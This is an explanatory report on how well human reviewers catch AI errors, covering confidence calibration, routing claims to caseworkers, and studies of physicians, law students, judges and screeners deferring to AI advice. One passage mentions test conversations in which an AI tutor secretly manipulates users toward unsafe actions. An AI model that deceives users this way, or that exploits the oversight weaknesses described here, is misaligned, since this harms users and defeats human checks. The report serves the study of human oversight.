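| Classifier | Predicting loan repayment | 6.4 | 0.6 | Nizri and colleagues |
| Stated confidence of GPT-5-mini | Mixed questions | 18.2 | 4.8 | Xu and colleagues |
| Agreement among 20 answers from GPT-5-mini | Multiple-choice questions only | 18.2 | 6.5 | Xu and colleagues |

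The table suggests that an office should correct raw scores of any kind if it has the data to do so. It does not prove that classifiers are better calibrated than language models, because the tasks differ.

### Calibrated scores that do not help

Suppose the AI is right on 92% of claims and gives every claim a score of 92%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but the scores would not help reviewers choose which claims to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this kind of example to separate calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones.

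The *AUROC*, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The office's three bands give about 0.83. Replacing the scores of 99%, 95% and 78% with the actual accuracy rates of 98%, 88% and 58% would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the claims would stay in the same order.

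Poor discrimination is therefore the more serious defect, since recalibration cannot fix it. Xu and colleagues compared many ways of scoring GPT-5-mini's answers. On 191 questions where the model had low confidence, averaging the stated confidence of the answers that agreed with the majority gave an AUROC of 0.79, while measures based on agreement alone gave roughly 0.69 to 0.73. On a separate set of 306 conversations, the model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. It was right on 77% of them, but every scoring method gave an AUROC of about 0.50, with or without recalibration, so using those scores to select cases for review would be about the same as selecting them at random.

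### Which claims to send to a caseworker

With good scores, the office can decide claim by claim whether a check is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong, which is one minus the score if the score is accurate. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong decision and *k* the cost of a review. Leaving the claim alone costs *qL* on average. Assuming a review always produces the right decision, the office should send the claim to a caseworker whenever *qL* is greater than *k*, that is, when *q* is above *k*/*L*. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who developed it for machines that read printed characters. The same kind of threshold can determine which answers are released without an employee reading them.

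Caseworkers are not always right, however. By the earlier formula, a review lowers the chance of a wrong decision by *qc* − (1 − *q*)*f*, which must exceed *k*/*L* for the review to pay for itself. The office should therefore review a claim when:

*q* > (*f* + *k*/*L*) / (*c* + *f*)

If reviews take no time, this is the break-even point from before, about 3.2% for the office's caseworkers. Suppose instead that a review takes ten minutes and a wrong decision does damage worth ten hours of work, so *k*/*L* is 1/60. Under Chow's original rule, the office would send every claim with more than a 1.7% chance of error to a caseworker. The corrected rule raises the threshold to 5.9%, so the office reviews only claims with a calibrated score below about 94%.

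The difference matters for the high band, where the AI is wrong on 2% of claims:

| Band | Claims | Wrong without review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 140 | 193 |
| Middling | 2,000 | 240 | 131 |
| Low | 1,000 | 420 | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 504 |

Under Chow's original rule, caseworkers would review all three bands, leaving 504 wrong decisions. Reviewing only the lower two would leave about 451 and save the office 7,000 reviews, or nearly 1,170 hours, a month. Reviewing only the low band would save more time but leave about 560 wrong decisions.

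These results assume that the scores are accurate. If the office used the uncorrected scores from the earlier table, the middling band would show 95%, just above the threshold of 94%. Caseworkers would then see only the low band, and the office would end up with 560 errors instead of 451. Recalibration would fix that, but it would not help if the AI gave high scores to 200 of the 420 wrong claims that belong in the low band. Reviewing the lower two bands would then leave about 571 errors, more than reviewing everything would leave. Recalibration might show that the high band had become less reliable, but it could not identify the 200 wrong claims.

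The calculation also applies the same 60% catch rate to every band, although claims the AI scores low are probably difficult for caseworkers too. The 60% could be an average of 81% in the high band, 65% in the middling band and 50% in the low band. Selective review would then leave 481 errors, and its advantage over reviewing everything would shrink from 53 errors to 23.

### When the hard cases are hard for people too

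The study by Xu and colleagues suggests that the drop on hard cases can be much steeper. They compiled 1,886 items testing knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and detecting deception. More than 420 people, recruited online and experienced in evaluating AI output, answered them without assistance. The researchers then selected the items in each group on which GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence. They used some of these to set the thresholds and the remaining 122 for the test.

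GPT-5-mini was wrong on 76 of the 122, so its low scores did pick out items where it needed help. But people working alone gave the right answer only 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI. Another group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own:

| | People alone | People shown the AI's top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Items the AI got right (46) | 43.5% correct | 60.9% correct |
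| Items the AI got wrong (76) | 19.3% correct | 24.6% correct |
| All 122 items | 28.4% correct | 38.3% correct |

The 17.4-point improvement on items the AI got right is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5.3-point change on items it got wrong could well be. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

These people were answering questions, not approving or rejecting proposals, but the office's formula still shows roughly how little they added. If we count their answers as reviews, they caught 24.6% of the AI's errors and turned 39.1% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Reviewers with these rates break even only if the AI is wrong at least 61% of the time. The AI was wrong on 62% of these items, so the reviewers barely improved on it even though the items came from its weakest area.

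Sending items to people based on confidence also barely improved accuracy across the full test set of 952 items. The AI alone was right on 68.9%, and the best routing rule reached 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could have added only about nine points. Xu and colleagues had too few items to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably, and their participants were not specialists. A caseworker who knows the benefit rules and can phone the claimant has information that these participants lacked, so the figures are not a reliable forecast for the office.

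Some of the errors did follow a pattern that confidence scores missed. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor secretly tried to get the user to do something unsafe. People spotted social manipulation that the AI checking the conversations missed, such as attempts to coax out a researcher's email address, but they overlooked technical threats that it caught, such as suspicious links. In that situation, it might work better to send cases to people by type, whatever the score, as in the earlier example of hardship that doesn't appear in any document.

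A system can also send people only part of a case. Xu and colleagues had the AI split items into smaller questions and pass on to people those it answered with less than 80% confidence. This seemed to help with questions that required several facts. On 20 such items, the combined answers were right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone. The method failed on every deception item. In one conversation, a tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link, but the AI split the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

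Tan and colleagues had more success in choosing which parts to send to humans. Language models assessed ten aspects of 3,408 papers submitted to a conference. Adding human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted the reviewers' overall scores nearly as well as adding all ten. Choosing the aspects on which humans and AI disagreed most worked substantially worse. If an AI always marks clarity one point too high, for example, subtracting a point corrects the error without human review. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews instead of asking reviewers for new ones, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

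A confidence score describes only the AI, but whether the AI or the person should decide also depends on the person. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tried to take both into account. In their experiment, 1,096 people estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. For some participants, a second model assessed each estimate and showed the algorithm's own figure only if that was likely to be more accurate, which happened for 37% of estimates. These participants scored 0.781 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.770 for those who always saw the algorithm's figure after making their own estimate, 0.719 for those who never saw it, and about 0.80 for the algorithm alone. They wrongly rated fewer defendants as likely to break the terms, but missed 51% of those who did, compared with 42% among people who always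 saw the figure.

### What people do with a score on the screen

The office can use scores to select claims without showing the scores to anyone. Showing them to caseworkers is meant to help caseworkers rely on the AI when the score is high and on themselves when it is low. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). They asked 72 people to use details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. In each of 40 trials, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Some saw a well-calibrated score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people.

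People who saw the scores chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people without scores chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores therefore worked as intended, but they did not make the final predictions significantly more accurate. People mostly agreed with the AI already when its confidence was high, and their own predictions were no better than the AI's when its confidence was low. Xu and colleagues met the same obstacle six years later with a far more capable AI.

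More recent studies disagree about how much attention people pay to the scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

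A score can also change how people judge themselves. Li and colleagues had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and state their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence score averaged 80.4%. While working with it, people's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's, and it stayed closer when they worked alone again. This happened even to participants who only watched the AI decide. Participants' accuracy did not change, averaging about 64% over the whole experiment, so most people became more overconfident. Before working with the AI, the more accurate participants also tended to be slightly more confident, but that link then disappeared. Telling people after each prediction whether they had been right weakened the shift in confidence towards the AI's.

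People use their own confidence to decide whether to accept advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence people had before seeing the AI's answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting that answer when it differed from their own. A caseworker whose confidence has risen after months of seeing high scores could therefore become less willing to accept a correction, without being any better at the job. Li and colleagues found that people whose confidence matched their accuracy less well rejected more of the AI's correct predictions and accepted fewer of its wrong ones, but their final decisions were less accurate overall.

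Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), including some of the same researchers, had earlier tested the effect of wrong scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify which city a photo showed, with advice from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups, but its average score was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. With accurate scores, the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points. The gain was only 7.2 points with inflated scores, because people accepted more wrong advice, and 6.5 points with scores that were too low, because they rejected more good advice. Only about a quarter of the people given misleading scores realised whether the scores were too high or too low.

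Telling people whether the scores were too high or too low did not significantly improve their results in a second experiment with another 126 participants, who also received feedback after each practice task. About three quarters of the people with misleading scores now recognised the problem, but they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its good advice. Correcting the scores before anyone sees them would be better.

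Calibrating a confidence score may do little to change how people respond to it. Nizri and colleagues showed 150 people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 played loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Calibrating the model made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. The researchers then adjusted the calibrated figures for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a behavioural economics theory of choice under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the values used in the study, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so the display shows roughly 90% when the calibrated figure is 79%. People's decisions followed the adjusted figures significantly more closely than the calibrated ones.

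Following the AI more closely improves decisions only where the AI is the better judge. Nizri and colleagues cite 2022 work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerated confidence made people's final decisions more accurate, the opposite of what happened with the city photos. The results may differ because exaggeration helps people who would otherwise ignore good advice and harms those who already follow it. For the benefits office, adjusted scores would also interfere with how claims are selected. The middling band, where the AI is right 88% of the time, would appear as about 96%, above the threshold for review. If the office wanted to show caseworkers adjusted scores, it would still have to use the calibrated ones to decide which claims they see.

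## Whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

The result of a review depends on what the caseworker does when the proposal is wrong, however the office selects claims for review. In studies with planted and real errors, the share that reviewers caught ranged from about one in ten to more than half.

### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an AI's advice starts out accurate and then gets worse. They asked 48 physicians (18 final-year medical students, 19 residents working under supervision and 11 experienced physicians) to listen to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. All of them read that the AI advising them had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers had edited the advice so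 that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's advice before they heard each recording. The other half heard the recording and answered before they saw the advice, then answered again. Researchers call this second procedure *cognitive forcing*, and it is meant to stop the AI's answer from shaping the reviewer's thinking. These physicians' first answers also show how well they classified the sounds without help.

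| Recordings | AI right | Physicians right after seeing the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81.45% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above the AI, below physicians without help |
| 21–30 | 50% | Above the AI, below physicians without help |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58.33% |

All the advice in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy there, 58.33%, is also their catch rate. That is not far above the 50% they could have got by tossing a coin. In the first block, where the AI made one error, accepting all the advice would have given them 90% accuracy. They scored lower, so they must have overturned at least 9.5% of the AI's correct answers.

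Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice did not help. In the last block, physicians who did so gave the right final answer 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, that gap could be due to chance. But the initial answers of those who answered first were about as accurate in the last block as in the others, so some of these physicians must have switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one.

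After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and when asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, which is still around the midpoint. The physicians who judged first lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although those answers had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

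A reviewer can therefore correct individual errors without noticing that the system has failed. A caseworker in the benefits office might overturn several odd refusals in one week, treat each as a separate mistake, and never report that an update has broken the AI.

### Wrong advice from language models

Physicians might spot a mistake more easily in a language model's complete diagnosis than in the heart-sound AI's one-word advice, especially if they have learned how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional sources. The researchers planted errors in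 three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and gave the other half recommendations without errors.

Assessors marked each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

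These averages cover all six cases, although only three had wrong advice. If the physicians given flawed advice did as well as the comparison group on the three cases with correct advice, their first choice was right on only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. This estimate is rough because those cases may have been easier or harder than the rest. The comparison group received correct AI advice, so the trial does not show whether physicians would have done better without the AI. It also does not show whether the training helped, because everyone received it.

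*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) compares wrong advice with no advice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions or declined to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the AI less and were more accurate, but they still declined to answer much less often than people without AI.

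The researchers picked these questions to make the AI fail, so they were a worst case. The drop in "I don't know" responses may matter more for an office than the drop in accuracy. A caseworker who is unsure about a claim can phone the claimant or ask a specialist, but she may be less likely to do either if every claim arrives with a plausible answer.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Stanford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In it, 416 people checked AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions, some alone and some with an AI assistant. People working alone were right 62.5% of the time, and those with help were right 61.7% or 64.5% of the time, depending on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, people working alone caught the mistake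 36.7% of the time, and people with help caught it only 20.6% of the time. People with help made up the difference by doing better on the items where the AI was right.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Many recommendations cannot be judged right or wrong at the time. Researchers can still measure how much a recommendation influences people by comparing how often their decisions match it when they see it and when they don't.

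Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, did this at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose. They asked 228 people, including 72 experts connected with MIT Solve, to screen 48 real entries to a competition on health equity. The screeners passed or failed each entry on five criteria while a timer counted down two and a half minutes. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and with a recommendation and written reasons for it.

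| Share of decisions that agreed with GPT-4 | Without seeing its recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Entries it recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Entries it recommended failing | 38% | about 60% | 65% |

Seeing GPT-4's recommendation and reasons raised screeners' agreement with it by 21 percentage points, so it changed at least one decision in five. Most of the changes were to entries that screeners would otherwise have passed. GPT-4 recommended failing 28 of the 48 entries, partly because the researchers required it to be at least 75% confident on every criterion to pass one. They chose that threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, to screen out more than half of the entries. Screeners who deferred to a "fail" were therefore also deferring to a threshold chosen for convenience.

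The written reasons made no difference when GPT-4 failed an entry on factual criteria. They were most persuasive when it failed an entry on matters of opinion, where people had the least to check them against. In those cases, people agreed with GPT-4 24% of the time without seeing its recommendation, about 44% of the time when they saw it, and just over 55% of the time when they also saw the reasons.

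Higher agreement could still be an improvement if GPT-4 was right. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than people alone, but that adding reasons brought no further gain. However, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a 2026 revision found that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, measured against those of an independent expert panel. People who read the reasons were less likely to override GPT-4 when it was wrong, and more often rejected entries that the panel would have advanced.

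### Law students who caught most of the mistakes

A study of court cases from July 2026 had a much better result. When someone is sued and does not respond, an American court can issue a *default judgment*, which usually gives the other side what it asked for. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court's staff are usually the only people who might notice that a claim is too old or lacks evidence.

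Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks such cases against seven legal requirements. It searches the filings, which average about 55 pages, extracts relevant quotations and tables, and confirms that each one appears in the documents. It then marks each requirement as satisfied or not, with a short explanation and links to the evidence. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each student 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students had the assistant, and the others had only the filings and the same list of requirements.

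| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date is proven and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt is proven | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address is proven | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Every sale of the debt is proven | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration is present | 97% | 98% | 99% |
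| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were more accurate than students alone on every requirement, and more accurate than the assistant alone on all but the last. Their lead over the assistant was only one to three points, which could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

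The students who used the assistant caught more than half of its errors but were only slightly more accurate than it was, because they also overturned some of its correct recommendations. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant was wrong about 7.3% of the time and these students about 6.3%. By the earlier formula, if they caught between half and all of its errors, they must have overturned roughly 3% to 7% of its correct recommendations.

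The gains were also uneven in spotting defective cases, which mattered most. When the plaintiff had requested more than the complaint allowed, students with the assistant noticed 94% of the time, compared with 61% for students alone. When proof was missing for one of the sales of the debt, both groups noticed only half the time. These rates are imprecise because only 18 reviews had the first defect and six had the second.

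### Why the law students did better

Having more time does not explain the difference well. By Worledge and colleagues' figures, students with the assistant spent about 37 seconds on each requirement, or a little over four minutes per case, well below the ten-minute limit. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked. Time may have mattered more at MIT Solve, where screeners had two and a half minutes for an entire application.

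It seems more important that the law students could use their time to check the assistant's answers against the source. If the assistant said that the last payment was on 4 December 2022, it quoted the sentence and linked to the page, so a student could check the date in seconds. Finding the date without help could mean reading dozens of pages. In the heart-sound trial, a physician who doubted the label "abnormal" could only listen again and make the same difficult judgement.

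*AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, makes a similar point about a reading comprehension experiment. People could check the AI's work by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos says people engage more with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

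This also helps explain why GPT-4's reasons did not help the screeners at MIT Solve. A screener can agree with a fluent paragraph on why a proposal lacks promise, but can't look anything up to check it. A reader can check a quotation from a sworn declaration and may find that it is the wrong one. In the benefits office, staff could more easily check an AI's proposal to refuse a claim because of high income if it showed the payslips and the sum instead of explaining its reasoning in general terms.

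However, quotations don't show what the AI overlooked. To be sure that no sale of the debt was missing, a student had to reconstruct the chain of owners, which takes reasoning as well as reading. The assistant saved less time on this task, and the saving was not statistically significant. A caseworker looking at three correctly quoted payslips would have the same difficulty noticing that the AI had missed a fourth.

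The studies also differed in other ways, so the quotations alone may not explain the results. The law students had a checklist and had just practised on sample cases. Their assistant was usually right and its errors occurred naturally, whereas the researchers in both physician trials inserted errors deliberately. None of these experiments varied only the kind of evidence.

### Judges and employment advisers

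Evidence from real decisions is scarcer, because researchers can rarely know what would have happened otherwise. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed researchers to address this problem with a randomised trial. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to require cash bail or to release the person on a written promise, known locally as a signature bond. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula combines these scores with other information to recommend cash bail or a signature bond. In the trial, judges received the scores and the recommendation only for randomly selected hearings.

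*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these decisions. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when they did not see it and 75.5% of the time when they did. The second figure is about as high as the agreement among the MIT Solve screeners who read GPT-4's reasons, but seeing the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 points among the judges, compared with 21 among the screeners. An organisation therefore cannot tell how much an AI influences its staff just from how often they agree with it.

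When the judges saw the algorithm's recommendations, they overrode harsh ones more often than lenient ones. They released people without cash bail in 48% of the cases where it recommended bail, but imposed bail in only 11% of the cases where it recommended release.

It is hard to tell whether the judges were right, because when a judge imposes bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved without it. But the two sets of hearings differed only in whether the judge saw the recommendation, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate the difference between their error rates without knowing either rate. They found no significant improvement from showing the recommendation. For missed court dates and violent crime, always following the algorithm would have produced more errors than the judges made, mainly by requiring bail from people who would not have caused trouble without it. By disagreeing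 with the algorithm, the judges therefore prevented some of the harm it could have done.

Employment advisers in Poland, by contrast, changed the category that the profiling algorithm had chosen for fewer than one jobseeker in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. If the algorithm had put only 10% of jobseekers in the wrong category, the advisers would have corrected at most a tenth of its errors.

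The two groups' jobs explain more of the contrast than psychology does. Judges are used to deciding for themselves, and the Wisconsin judges could ignore the recommendation in roughly a quarter of cases. Some of the Polish advisers had managers who discouraged or forbade changes, so an adviser who spotted an error might reasonably have left it alone.

### Earlier studies and the effect of expertise

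Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found the same failures in a simulated flight task, in which some participants had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it made two kinds of mistake, which researchers still distinguish. *Omission errors* are problems people miss because the aid did not flag them. *Commission errors* occur when people follow the aid's wrong instruction, as some participants did even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

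In the benefits office, a reviewer who accepts the AI's wrong refusal makes a commission error, while one who misses a payslip that the AI overlooked makes an omission error. Most of the experiments described here test only commission errors, because they measure whether people accept a wrong answer they are given.

Some of the best evidence on whether expertise protects reviewers from wrong recommendations comes from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to tianpan.co (2026), a technology blog, radiologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists did about as well with correct suggestions, but were right only roughly 20% of the time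 with wrong ones. Experience more than doubled the rate at which radiologists caught wrong suggestions, but the most experienced still missed over half of them.

Experience does not always help reviewers catch wrong recommendations. In the heart-sound trial, it made no measurable difference. At MIT Solve, GPT-4's recommendations influenced experts and non-experts by similar amounts overall. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six readers are a small group, but the result is plausible because a tool that directs attention elsewhere can reduce the accuracy of the best readers most.

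Requarth also describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing a manipulated asking price. The price influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. If caseworkers are similar, asking experienced staff whether the AI sways them will not produce a useful answer.

Years in a job are also a crude measure of skill. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on research led by David Dobolyi into face recognition, an ability that varies widely between people. Those who scored highest on tests of it generally agreed most with the study's algorithms. An organisation could therefore choose better people to check face matches by testing candidates than by relying on their job titles, and the same could be true of people who read payslips.

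A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, the broadest summary of earlier work, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the humans were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The later studies only partly fit this pattern. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was better than the physicians and they made its results worse, as the meta-analysis would suggest. In the other three blocks, the physicians were better than the AI, so the combination should have had a good chance of beating both, but its performance fell between the two. People need some idea of how good an AI is to know when to rely on themselves, and these physicians had been told that it was excellent. The law students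 did better than the pattern would suggest, slightly improving on the results of an assistant that was better than they were.

### Where catch rates were high and low

A low catch rate can have two causes. Reviewers may be unable to decide the case correctly with or without the AI, or they may be able to decide it but let the AI talk them out of the right answer. Comparing reviewers with people who worked on the same cases without AI helps separate the two:

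| Cases on which the AI was wrong | Right with the AI's advice | Right without it |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings (Worledge and colleagues) | More than half | Slightly higher |
| Heart sounds, last block (Schlicker and colleagues) | 58.3% | Higher |
| Checks of AI answers (Illingworth) | 20.6% | 36.7% |
| Questions chosen to make the AI fail (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 9% | 27% |
| Questions on which the AI had low confidence (Xu and colleagues) | 24.6% | 19.3% |

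People who could do the task fairly well by themselves caught the largest share of wrong recommendations. The items in Xu and colleagues' study, described in the previous section, were very hard for people with or without advice. By contrast, people who answered Marcoccia and colleagues' questions lost two thirds of the accuracy they would have had without the AI.

If caseworkers cannot recognise a wrong decision on a certain type of claim even without the AI, asking them to be more vigilant will achieve little, and the office should send those claims to specialists or gather more evidence. If they can recognise wrong decisions on their own but miss them once they see the AI's proposal, the office should change how and when it shows the proposal. The audit described earlier, in which caseworkers decide claims without seeing the AI's proposal, would show which problem the office has.

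The percentages do not transfer well to an office. In the last block of the heart-sound trial the AI was always wrong, and in Qazi and colleagues' trial it was wrong on half the cases for one group. An office whose AI is wrong on 8% of claims gives its staff far fewer errors to find, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. On the other hand, the physicians had only a recording and a few details about each patient, whereas in a clinic they could have examined the patient.

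Working conditions may matter even more. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 Los Angeles cases in which a creditor had requested a default judgment and found six with defects serious enough that the court should have refused, but the court had granted all six. The law students who worked without AI rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. They were new to the task, but they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have about four minutes on average.

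## Drafts that an employee approves

The court assistant in Los Angeles gave its readers seven points to check and linked each one to the evidence. A draft for approval usually comes without such a list, so the employee has to work out which parts of the finished text could be wrong.

### From the request to the sent letter

When a decision arrives in the benefits office, such as the refusal of the woman's claim for housing support, the system works out what kind of letter to write and which facts to give the AI. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch hospital that handled patients' messages similarly. One model sorted each message into one of four categories, such as medications or test results. Another then drafted a reply from the message, a fixed set of instructions for that category and selected parts of the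 patient's record. Anything the selection leaves out is missing from every later step. If the office's system doesn't pass on a note that the woman has just lost her job, the AI may write an otherwise faultless letter about circumstances that no longer apply.

The AI then writes the letter. It may state the wrong appeal deadline, add a reason the caseworker never gave, or leave out the paragraph on emergency payments.

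The employee is supposed to read the draft before approving it. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study of software that writes clinical notes, puts reading speed at about 240 words a minute. At that speed, a 300-word letter takes 75 seconds to read once, not counting any time spent checking the claim file. An employee who spends 30 seconds on the letter can read less than half of it. An employee who reads every word will still miss a wrong deadline if she doesn't know the correct one and doesn't look it up.

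The employee then edits, approves or discards the letter. She may improve the tone but leave the deadline unchanged, or correct one mistake and stop looking for others. She may also add a mistake. Discarding the letter takes more work than approving it with a click, because she must write a new one. The Dutch hospital required clinicians to review a draft before sending it, a step that software can enforce without ensuring that anyone reads carefully.

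Finally, the letter goes out under the employee's name. The woman cannot tell which sentences a human considered, and she has good reason to trust the deadline it gives. If that deadline is wrong, the office may find out only when she appeals too late.

### Why drafts are harder to check than recommendations

A caseworker who gets a recommendation has one proposal to accept or reject, but a letter contains many statements, any of which can be wrong. Suppose it contains 12, each with a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole letter is right is 0.99 to the power of 12, or about 89%, so roughly one letter in nine contains a mistake. The employee could not work out where to look from a confidence score of 89% for the letter, or from 12 scores of 99%.

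Omissions are even harder to spot. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that the reviewer must recognise what is absent. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) examined 201 AI-drafted replies to real patient messages and found that they often failed to ask for information the clinician would need. In a case from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, so a reviewer who checked only the statements in it might have approved it.

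Errors in an AI's draft are also harder to notice because the draft reads just as smoothly where it is wrong. A reader who sees clumsy sentences in a hurried letter may suspect that the facts are careless too, but an AI's draft doesn't offer that clue. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote legal briefs that gave up points the client didn't need to concede, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. The cited cases were real, and the errors could pass for ordinary legal writing.

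Correcting a draft can take longer than writing a new text, which gives the employee a reason to approve a mediocre draft unchanged. To correct it, she has to read it, compare it with the file, decide what to keep and make the sentences she keeps fit the ones she adds.

### Twenty physicians and four flawed drafts

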